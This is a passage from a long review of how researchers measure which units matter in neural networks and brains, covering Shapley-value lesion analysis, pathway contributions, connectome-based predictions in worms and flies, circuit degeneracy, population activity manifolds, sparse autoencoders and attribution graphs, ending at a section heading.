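Methods that examined one area at a time wrongly identified several areas as important even when only one mattered. A likely reason is that strokes follow the blood vessels, so irrelevant areas tend to be damaged along with the one that matters. Shapley analysis was considerably more accurate, but so was another method that considered all the areas jointly without using Shapley values. The advantage therefore seems to come from analysing the areas together. Zavaglia and colleagues prepared the training data for the two joint methods in several ways and kept the more accurate results, which may have inflated those methods' measured accuracy.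 They cite an earlier comparison of thirteen methods that found no clear advantage for joint analysis.

### From digit classifiers to a language model

In artificial networks, Shapley values have been good at finding small groups of units that the network can't work well without. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters didn't change it.

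Dixit and colleagues studied how training affects this concentration. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with regularisation, which penalises large weights. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 most important ones reduced the regularised networks to chance accuracy, while the others still recognised half of the digits. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not lower the regularised networks' accuracy.

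To measure how evenly a network spreads its work, Dixit and colleagues squared each neuron's contribution and divided it by the sum of all the squares, giving a share pᵢ. They then calculated

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

D is 1 if all N neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. For two neurons with contributions of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and D is 0.47. Regularised networks had lower D, and a few of their neurons became hubs that contributed to many digits. The digit 9 involved the most neurons and the digit 1 the fewest.

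Regularisation also changed how well a neuron's weights indicated its importance. The average size of a neuron's weights correlated strongly with its Shapley value in regularised networks, but the correlation was close to zero in unregularised networks with about 50 neurons or fewer, which was barely enough for the task. The common assumption that neurons with large weights are important may therefore hold only for networks that have more neurons than the task needs or were trained with a penalty on large weights.

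Dixit and colleagues then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight "experts". These are large blocks of neurons, and the model uses two of the eight for each word or part of a word. They measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Experts in the early layers tended to contribute to every task, while those in later layers were more specialised. Removing one particular expert in the first layer lowered the average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, but the model did about as well as before without the other seven experts in that layer.

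The experts' contributions to arithmetic also predicted how removing them would affect a different test, a set of school maths word problems. Mixtral solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing the single most important expert. Without the top 40, it solved none. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies experts the model needs, but weaker evidence that those experts do arithmetic, because the early experts contribute to everything and a model without them might fail at any task.

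### Contributions along pathways

Averaging over combinations can still hide what a unit does if it affects the output by several routes. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides the output among complete pathways from input to output. The method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value. It multiplies the effects of each unit on the next along a pathway at each step, then adds up the products over all the steps.

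They illustrate this with a circuit that computes

d = a + b − ab

If a and b are each 0 or 1, this is the circuit in which either unit suffices. Both units excite the output directly and feed a third unit, c, which multiplies them and inhibits the output. When a and b are both 1, the pathways contribute as follows.

| Pathway | Contribution | Effect of removing only this pathway |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | Output falls by 1 |
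| b → d | 1 | Output falls by 1 |
| a → c → d | −1/2 | Output rises by 1 |
| b → c → d | −1/2 | Output rises by 1 |

The contributions add up to the actual output of 1. Unit a contributes 1 directly and −1/2 through c, for a total of 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. Separating the pathways also shows that the redundancy comes from c. The two direct routes would together produce an output of 2, and c cancels the excess.

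Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a trained digit classifier. One neuron was active for images of a 3 but had almost no effect on the network's score for "3". It sent strong signals along thousands of routes, some raising the score and others lowering it, and they nearly cancelled out. A unit with no net effect may therefore still have strong effects along individual routes. This is a different explanation for a null result from backup heads and self-repair in language models.

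They also analysed a model of the mouse retina with two layers of 16 unit types each, which gives 256 pathways between types. For one output cell at one moment, three of these pathways were enough to reproduce most of the pattern of light and dark that the cell was responding to. This finding is about the model, which matches the retina only moderately. Across 36 recorded cells, the median correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.42, or 0.60 after correction for recording noise.

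The method uses derivatives, so it requires every connection weight and can't be applied directly to a living brain. Its results also depend on the baseline, and they don't always equal Shapley values. The computation is fast for small networks. An algorithm that searches only the most promising pathways found the 100,000 strongest out of about 10²⁸ in eleven minutes on a laptop. The computation isn't yet practical for single neurons in large language models, since even GPT-2 small would need 2.5 terabytes of memory to store the derivatives between one pair of layers.

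### What the numbers depend on

Sampling makes it possible to estimate Shapley values, but the estimates still take a lot of computation. Estimating them for Mixtral took just under nine days on one powerful processor, even though the units were blocks of neurons rather than single neurons. Ghorbani and Zou saved time by concentrating on the filters that might be among the most important, and by ignoring combinations that removed so much of the network that it effectively stopped working.

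Those nearly empty networks add computing time, and they also make the Shapley value a poor guide to normal operation. The formula gives equal weight to combinations of every size, so about half the weight in a unit's value falls on states in which most of the other units are missing. A network never enters such states in normal use. If 100 interchangeable neurons do their job whenever at least 90 of them are intact, each has a Shapley value of 1/100, yet losing up to ten of them would change nothing. The value is a fair share of the credit for the output, but it doesn't predict what a lesion will do.

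The states also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing units. Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's average output, while Dixit and colleagues set the neurons in their digit networks to zero. As with single ablations, the two choices can give different answers, and here the choice affects hundreds of units at once.

A unit's value depends on the score used to measure it. Ghorbani and Zou also applied their method to a face-recognition model that made more mistakes on Black women. Using that disparity as the score, they found a few filters responsible for much of it, and removing them reduced the disparity without much loss of overall accuracy. In Dixit and colleagues' unregularised networks, some neurons helped with certain digits and interfered with others, so such a neuron could appear to do nothing when scored on overall accuracy.

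Even with a good score and realistic replacements, an average doesn't describe a mechanism. Dixit and colleagues say that their method shows what each unit does but not how, and "what" means only how much the unit contributes to each output. Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to identify which two connections to examine. They learned why those connections mattered by watching the neurons' activity with the self-connection removed, and by knowing that neuron 0 meant "no action".

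Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that it is currently impossible to lesion every combination of units in an animal's brain. They suggest building artificial networks whose connections follow the pattern in a real brain, lesioning many combinations of units in those networks, and then testing the most interesting predictions in animals. The predictions would be useful only if a brain's connections largely determine how it responds to damage.

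## Do the wiring and the parameters settle how the whole behaves?

A connectome is a complete map of the connections in a nervous system. Neuroscientists have one for the worm *C. elegans* and one for the brain of the adult fruit fly. A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but it leaves out many parameters, such as how strong each connection is and how easily each neuron fires.

A unit's place in the wiring may therefore not predict its influence, and researchers may be unable to infer from a system's behaviour which parameters produced it.

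### Central units and influential units

The simplest measure of a unit's place in a network is its degree, the number of connections it has. Another is eigenvector centrality, which gives more credit for connections to units that are themselves central:

cᵢ = (1/λ) Σ wᵢⱼ cⱼ

Here cᵢ is the centrality of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection with unit j, and λ is a constant for the whole network (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths). A unit connected to two hubs scores higher than one connected to two outliers, although both have a degree of 2.

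Suppose four neurons each excite a fifth, which has no outgoing connections. The fifth has the highest degree, but silencing it has no effect on the others. Counting only outgoing connections would solve the problem here, but many studies of brain networks estimate connections from correlations, which have no direction.

Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested centrality on simulated networks of 10 to 50 variables. The connections ran one way and formed no loops, so each variable's causal effect was known. Dablander and Hinne generated 5,000 observations from each network, used them to estimate an undirected network, and compared the variables' centrality with their true effects.

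The average rank correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. In networks of 30 or more variables, it fell as the connections became denser and eventually turned negative. In most settings, choosing the most central variable was no better than choosing at random for finding the most influential one. The likely reason is the same as in the five-neuron example. Variables at the end of the causal order have many causes and few effects, but an undirected network does not distinguish between the two.

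Eigenvector centrality was the exception and tracked causal influence well, especially in dense networks. It lost much of this advantage when the connection strengths averaged zero instead of being mostly positive. Dablander and Hinne consider that case less realistic, but it may fairly describe a circuit that mixes excitation and inhibition.

Knowing the wiring doesn't fully settle how a network behaves. Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2019), in *The dynamic importance of nodes is poorly predicted by static topological features*, simulated small networks with known connections. Each unit had two possible states and tended to match its neighbours, with some noise. A unit's centrality in the wiring poorly predicted how much the rest of the network changed when the researchers nudged that unit slightly, but predicted it better when they intervened forcefully. Which unit had the most influence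 also depended on the amount of noise and the size of the intervention, even though the wiring stayed the same.

An older study, *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, measured how much removing a node changes λ, which affects how easily activity spreads. In one real-world network, removing any of many nodes with only one or two connections in each direction changed λ far more than removing some nodes with roughly a hundred. A node with few connections can have this large an effect if those connections lead to the densest part of the network.

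### Sparse wiring, widespread influence

Signals travel along chains of connections, so a unit can influence many units it isn't directly connected to. If each of 100 units connects to five others, a signal can reach up to 25 units in two steps and possibly all 100 in three.

ICNS Hamburg's talk *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks* describes an echo state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed. The network was sparse, but every unit could influence others, often through intermediate units, so knowing that one unit affected another was almost uninformative. To measure how large each effect was, the researchers calculated Shapley values for each unit's influence on each of the others.

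In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022) found that a unit's influence was largely independent of the wiring in a well-tuned network, but was determined by the wiring in a badly tuned network with the same connections.

A small linear circuit shows how one parameter can make this difference. Unit A connects to B, and B to C, each with strength 1. A also connects directly to C, with strength 0.1. Each step multiplies the signal by a gain, g, so A's direct effect on C is 0.1g and its effect through B is g². The direct effect is twice as large as the indirect one when g is 0.05, but the indirect effect is nine times as large when g is 0.9. Someone who knew all three connections but not the gain couldn't tell which route had the larger effect.

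### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

*C. elegans* is a good test in a real nervous system because its connectome is the most mature of any animal's. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium, which rises with neural activity, in the other neurons there. Their combined data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs.

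In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the second. This was more likely for directly connected pairs than for pairs with only indirect connections, and it became less likely as the shortest route between the neurons grew longer. But for a large fraction of directly connected pairs, there was positive evidence that the second neuron did not respond.

A comparison of direct connections with total effects isn't quite fair, since signals take every available route. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using the number of contacts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation did identify pairs that tended to respond more strongly. As a prediction of how large each response would be, however, it had a negative R²:

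R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A negative value means that the predictions were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measured responses improved the agreement, but it remained poor as long as the model was limited to the connections in the wiring diagram.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without wires. They can release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. Their responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a connection.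 The sensory neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because of a peptide.

The team found 53 pairs that seemed to communicate only wirelessly. This is probably an undercount, because a pair that also had a wired route could still communicate in the mutants and so be missed. But wireless signals explain only part of the mismatch, since the mutants' responses also matched the wiring poorly, though better than those of ordinary worms.

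Some of the disagreement may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties that anatomy doesn't show. The worms were also immobilised, and the genetic changes the experiment required made them much less active than normal worms. Neither problem easily explains RID's strong effects on neurons it barely contacts.

Randi and colleagues also found that the measured responses best predicted the correlations in the worms' spontaneous activity, followed by the simulation and, last, a plain count of contacts. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a simulation without wireless signals grouped the neurons differently from the atlas, although the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a strict comparison.

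### Predictions that worked in the fly

Models of the fruit fly have been more successful. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and made each connection excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical the sending neuron was predicted to release. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which the fly needs to begin feeding. Experiments with flies also confirmed predictions about which neurons can make the motor neurons fire.

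These predictions are mostly about which cells a strong sensory signal reaches, and that is easier to predict than the exact size of every response. The wiring may also matter more when a signal travels mainly in one direction, from taste to movement. The model leaves out neuropeptides, so its success doesn't show that they are unimportant for slower or less direct effects.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated the missing parameters by assuming what the circuit was for. They built a network with the connections among 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then trained its unknown parameters until it could detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training. The wiring and the task together predicted much that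 the wiring alone did not determine. But a researcher who assumed the wrong task would presumably get the wrong parameters.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) examines how much a connectome leaves undetermined. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used one artificial network to stand in for a brain and trained a second to reproduce its output. Both had the same connection strengths, which is more information than any connectome provides, but the second network started without the right properties for individual neurons. It often learned to produce the correct output with quite different internal activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons often matched too. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a modest number of recordings could make a connectome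 much more useful.

### What recordings can add

Recordings can sometimes recover the wiring itself. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal connectivity measures for pulse-output network reconstruction*, compared four statistical measures of how well one neuron's past spikes predict another's. One was Granger causality, which had done little better than plain correlation on the microprocessor. Let C(m) be the correlation between one neuron's spikes and the other's m time steps earlier. For brief spikes and weakly dependent neurons, they proved that approximately

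Granger causality = 2 × transfer entropy = Σ C(m)²

where the sum runs over the delays considered. Transfer entropy measures the same kind of prediction without assuming that it is linear. The fourth measure, mutual information at a single delay, is approximately half of C(m)². The choice among the four therefore hardly matters under these conditions.

All four measures identified direct connections well in a simulated network and in recordings from mouse cortex. *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (2021) reports 100% accurate reconstruction of the simulated network, where a connection's signal peaked at a delay of about three milliseconds. The chip may have been harder because its transistors all follow one clock, so unrelated transistors often switch at the same time.

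This success is compatible with the mismatch in the worm. A delay of a few milliseconds helps single out direct connections, whereas the worm atlas includes activity along every route during the next 30 seconds. The measures recovered which neurons contact which, but nobody silenced or stimulated a neuron to test what the connections did.

Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, tested predictions with an intervention. They recorded from 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys resting in the dark, then stimulated one electrode at a time. They predicted the effects using convergent cross-mapping, which is based on the idea that if cluster A drives cluster B, the history of B's activity contains information about A's. The better A's activity can be reconstructed from B's, the more A is presumed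 to influence B.

The more strongly this analysis linked a cluster of neurons to the stimulated one, the more that cluster's activity changed after the stimulation. Each cluster consisted of the neurons around one electrode, and the researchers measured how much its activity changed, whatever the direction. Nearby clusters usually changed most, but the prediction still worked after the researchers corrected for distance, and it did better than predictions from Granger causality and transfer entropy. The experiment shows that resting activity can predict an intervention's effect on other neurons. It didn't test whether resting activity can predict the effect on behaviour, because the researchers kept the current too weak to move the monkeys' eyes.

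### Different parameters, same rhythm

Even someone who could predict behaviour perfectly from the parameters might not be able to infer the parameters from the behaviour, because different parts or parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. This is called degeneracy. The best-known demonstration concerns the pyloric rhythm, in which a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters fires in a fixed sequence to move part of the stomach.

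Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, which gave 20.25 million circuits. About 20% produced a rhythm with the right general pattern. About 450,000, or 2.2%, also had timing within the range measured in lobsters, and some of these had almost identical activity despite very different neurons and connections. The parameters matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, but you can't tell from the rhythm which of the successful combinations an animal has.

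Real animals vary too. In *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons in different animals*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) compared the same identified neuron across crabs and found two- to fourfold differences in several of its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed why averaging measurements from animals that differ can give misleading results. They randomly varied five conductances, each of which determines how much current one type of channel can carry, and kept the model neurons that fired one spike per burst. A model neuron built with the average conductances of this group fired three spikes per burst.

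The average of the successful settings failed because those settings formed a curved region that did not contain their mean. Suppose a neuron works if the product of two conductances is between 3 and 5. Conductances of 1 and 4 work, as do 4 and 1, but the average of these settings is 2.5 and 2.5, which fails because the product is 6.25.

| Neuron | First conductance | Second conductance | Product | Product after the first conductance falls by 0.9 |
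|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 4 (works) | 0.4 (fails) |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 4 (works) | 3.1 (works) |
| Average of P and Q | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 (fails) | 4 (works) |

P and Q lie on the curve where the product of the conductances is 4, but their average lies off that curve, on the straight line between them. If the neuron instead worked whenever the sum of the conductances was 5, the solutions would lie on a straight line and the average of any two would also work.

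In the last column, reducing the first conductance makes P fail but not Q, although the two behaved identically before. An experimenter who did this as a lesion experiment would conclude that the first type of channel is necessary if the animal had neurons like P, but not if it had neurons like Q. Something similar seems to happen in crabs. In *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) report that the pyloric rhythm kept its sequence well between 7 and 23 °C. At higher temperatures the rhythm became irregular or stopped, and among crabs used to cold water the timing varied more from one animal to the next.

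### Different algorithms for one task

Artificial networks are degenerate in an obvious way, because neurons within a layer can exchange places. Suppose a network calculates the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. One neuron computes x − y, another computes y − x, each turns negative results into zero, and the output is their sum. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every incoming weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Researchers can avoid this particular failure by matching up the neurons before averaging.

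Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Small changes in a network's design or its random starting weights led the networks to learn different methods, and some networks used more than one at once.

A network using the "clock" method adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, 4 is at 120° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 270°, which is the position of 9. A network using the "pizza" method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 135°, and doubles this angle to reach the same answer. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the numbers are further apart, and for exact opposites such as 1 and 7 it is at the centre and has no direction. The networks compensate for this by using several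 dials with different spacings. The two methods give the same answers, but only the pizza method produces a signal whose strength depends on how far apart the numbers are.

Whether these are really two algorithms is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that such networks all follow a single, more abstract procedure and differ only in how they carry it out. Both views can be right if one describes the steps in more detail than the other.

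In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They define an interpretation as an account, at a chosen level of detail, of the procedure a network carries out. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

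To apply this idea, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then compare the networks' internal activity by asking how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles its own original. The score is

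1 − |s − 1|

where s is the proportion of the first network's variants that are closer to their own original, plus the same proportion for the second. If both proportions are a half, s is 1 and so is the score. If every variant is closer to its own original, s is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks with known procedures. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the procedures. Networks with the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

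Sun and Toneva then returned to completing sentences with "Mary" or "John". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia family of language models uses a different one. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Pythia models of very different sizes appeared to share an interpretation, so studying a small one might be enough to understand how a large one does this task. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

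The test is limited in practice because someone has to know which parts of a network are irrelevant before making the variants. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies. Intermediate scores are also difficult to interpret. When they compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, the score was 0.48, and it was higher for some tokens that depend on grammar, such as full stops and closing brackets. A high score doesn't identify the shared procedure, and several explanations may fit even a single network. The score applies only to the task tested, so two models that complete these sentences in the same way might still do arithmetic differently.

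## Do population patterns and learned features indicate behaviour better than single neurons?

Crabs with quite different ion channels can produce the same stomach rhythm, and networks with different weights can complete a sentence in the same way. If single units can vary this much while the behaviour stays the same, it may be better to study the patterns that many units form together. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) imagine a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in the same positions relative to one another, than by moving atoms separately.

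### Activity as a point in space

Imagine a space with one axis for each neuron. The activity of all the neurons at one moment is a point in this space, and during a movement or a decision the point traces a path. Neurons influence one another and share inputs, so the point visits only a small part of the space, which Jazayeri and Afraz call the intrinsic manifold. If this part is roughly flat, a few numbers are enough to describe the activity. Each is a weighted sum:

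m = Σ uᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and uᵢ is its weight in the pattern.

Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, studied 7,884 neurons from the motor cortex of mice that had to lick left or right. Five patterns accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the neurons' activity averaged over trials. But averaging removes a lot of variation, and the task had only two correct responses. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that activity looks low-dimensional because most experiments are simple.

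A pattern can account for most of the variance and still hardly affect behaviour. In the three-unit network described earlier, x₁ and x₂ shared a lot of noise, and the output was the sign of x₁ − x₂. The direction of greatest variance accounts for 97% of the variance in these two units, but moving along it raises both by nearly the same amount, so x₁ − x₂ barely changes. The output depends almost entirely on the direction that accounts for the other 3%.

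To show that a pattern causes behaviour, an experimenter has to change it. Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish on-manifold changes, which produce another pattern that the neurons normally form, from off-manifold changes, which don't. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate. Changing their rates from (4, 4) to (7, 7) is on-manifold, and changing them to (7, 1) is off-manifold. But if a third neuron normally matches them and the experimenter leaves it at 4, the state is (7, 7, 4), which the circuit never produces. So an experimenter who records only the first two neurons could mistake an off-manifold change for an on-manifold one.

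### Pushing activity along a line and away from it

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of change in a part of the mouse hypothalamus that influences aggression. Activity there seemed to have a line attractor, a line of states on which it can settle at any point. Its position on the line could store a level, such as how aggressive the mouse is.

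The mice had to keep their heads still under the microscope, so they watched other mice fight. The researchers used a model of each mouse's recordings to identify neurons that contributed to slow activity along the line, and others that contributed to faster activity at right angles to it. Once the fighting mice had gone, the researchers used light to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

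| Neurons activated | Effect on the activity pattern |
|---|---|
| Five "along the line" neurons (8 mice) | Moved along the line and stayed further along after each pulse, levelling off after the third |
| Five "off the line" neurons (7 mice) | Left the line during each pulse, then returned close to where it started |
| Random neurons that contributed to neither | No movement in either direction |

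The first group of neurons became about as active as when the mice had watched fights, so the stimulation did not push them far beyond their normal range. Untargeted neurons that contributed to the line also became more active, which is good evidence that connections within the circuit help to maintain the line. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that after researchers briefly inhibited a similar circuit in female mice, its activity returned to the nearest resting point on the line.

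However, neither kind of stimulation visibly changed the behaviour of Vinograd and colleagues' mice. The experiment shows that activity on the line causes later activity, but does not show that it causes aggression. The evidence for a link with aggression is a correlation from earlier work, in which mice with more stable lines were more aggressive.

### Large patterns with small effects

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) used light to excite neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys for 200 milliseconds and measured the effect on reaching. The light moved the activity pattern further than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching. Much of this shift was along the directions in which activity varies most during normal reaching. Yet the path of the reach did not change, and the shift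 faded quickly after the light went off. The only effect on behaviour was a slightly slower reaction in one condition.

To explain this, the researchers built a model with between 1,500 and 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units (N). Only K = N/100 dimensions could sustain the slow activity that the task needs. The part of a random push that falls within those dimensions has an expected length of

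√(K/N) = √(1/100) = 0.1

times the length of the whole push. The rest first makes the excitatory and inhibitory units more active together, which looks like a large change in normal activity, and then their effects cancel out. The researchers had fitted the model only to trials without stimulation, but it still reproduced the monkeys' neural responses to the light.

In two other monkeys, electrical stimulation did deflect the hand in some sessions. Stimulation affected behaviour more when it distorted the task-related pattern more. O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation alters reaching only to the extent that it alters activity in the small subspace. By Jazayeri and Afraz's standard, the link between distortion and behaviour is still a correlation, because the researchers controlled the current and not the distortion. The current might have affected the hand by another route and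 distorted the pattern as a side effect.

Changing a pattern that predicts a choice well can have little effect on the choice. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the activity of their mouse neurons. Their main version had ten dimensions, of which three tracked the stimulus, the choice and the response, and seven were "residual" dimensions that barely distinguished left from right. Pushing the network along the choice dimension had little effect on its final choice, except late in the delay before the response. Pushing it along certain residual dimensions reversed the choice, although each accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variance.

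A small example shows how this can happen. Let c be the choice signal and r a residual signal, and suppose that at each step

new c = 0.5c + 4r

new r = 0.5r

An increase of 1 in c halves at every step. An increase of 1 in r instead raises c by 4 at the next step, and c stays there for one more step before declining. If reversing a choice takes a change of 3 in c, only the increase in r is enough.

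The model's individual neurons behaved similarly. Disturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most closely aligned with an influential residual dimension reversed the choice, even though their firing differed between left and right by only 0.3 spikes per second. Firing differed by 15 spikes per second in the neurons most closely aligned with the choice dimension, but the choice signal recovered after the researchers disturbed them. These results come from a model, although Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues cite experiments in mice that found the same thing. Random disturbances outside all ten dimensions had no effect, so the full set of dimensions captured what mattered to the model's choice, whereas the three easiest to interpret did not.

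In a brain–computer interface, the experimenter decides how the recorded neurons move a cursor, so the link between activity and movement is known. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, changed this mapping in monkeys. The monkeys usually regained control within hours if the new mapping worked with patterns their neurons already produced, but made much less progress if it required new ones. The manifold of existing patterns therefore limited what they could learn quickly. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* found that, in a simulated network, a new mapping disrupted reaching only if it rotated activity out of the manifold. The limit isn't permanent, since Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019), in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, found that monkeys could produce new patterns after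 several days of training.

The most direct test would be to impose a chosen activity pattern while an animal makes a decision. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* demonstrates a way to do this in mice telling smooth sandpaper from rough, with the live activity pattern determining when and how to stimulate.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

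In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, but they still have to decide which patterns to look for. Mechanistic interpretability usually assumes that the basic unit of analysis is the feature, not the neuron, and that different models contain similar features, as He and colleagues note. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for features without anyone naming them in advance. It takes a list of activations, x, from one layer of a language model and computes

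fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is its direction, which has a length of 1. The reconstruction x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, c and dᵢ to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

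The earlier example of superposition used two neurons to represent three features, with B at (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned B's direction can reconstruct this point with a total feature activity of 1. An autoencoder whose directions follow the two neurons' axes would need 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. Both reconstruct the point perfectly, but the first has a lower loss because its sparsity term is smaller.

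The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If B is present with a strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9, even though the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features. For example, the one that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses on a Llama model has about 131,000 features, of which 64 can be active at a time.

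Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The objective used to learn features doesn't include what the language model does next, so a feature can describe the activations well but have no effect on the output, like the imaginary animal's monitor unit.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for graphing how features affect one another on a single prompt. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of a model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing their activity.

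1. They run the model and record which features are active, where each attention head is looking, and how much the model rescales its running total.
2. They replace the neurons with the features and add an error term at each layer, so that the result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention and rescaling at their recorded values. One feature's direct effect on another's input is then its activity multiplied by a constant. If the activity is 2 and the constant is 1.5, the effect is 3.
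4. They draw these effects as arrows from the prompt, through the features, to the predicted word, and remove the parts that matter least.

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it confirms that the answer depends on the intermediate step.

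Such clear results were not typical. The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples captured only a small part of the mechanism. Without error terms to correct it, the largest transcoder for a smaller model predicted the same next word as that model on only half of the test prompts. The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do, because the method holds attention constant. Choosing where to attend may be most of the computation needed to answer a multiple-choice question.

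### Features that respond and features that steer

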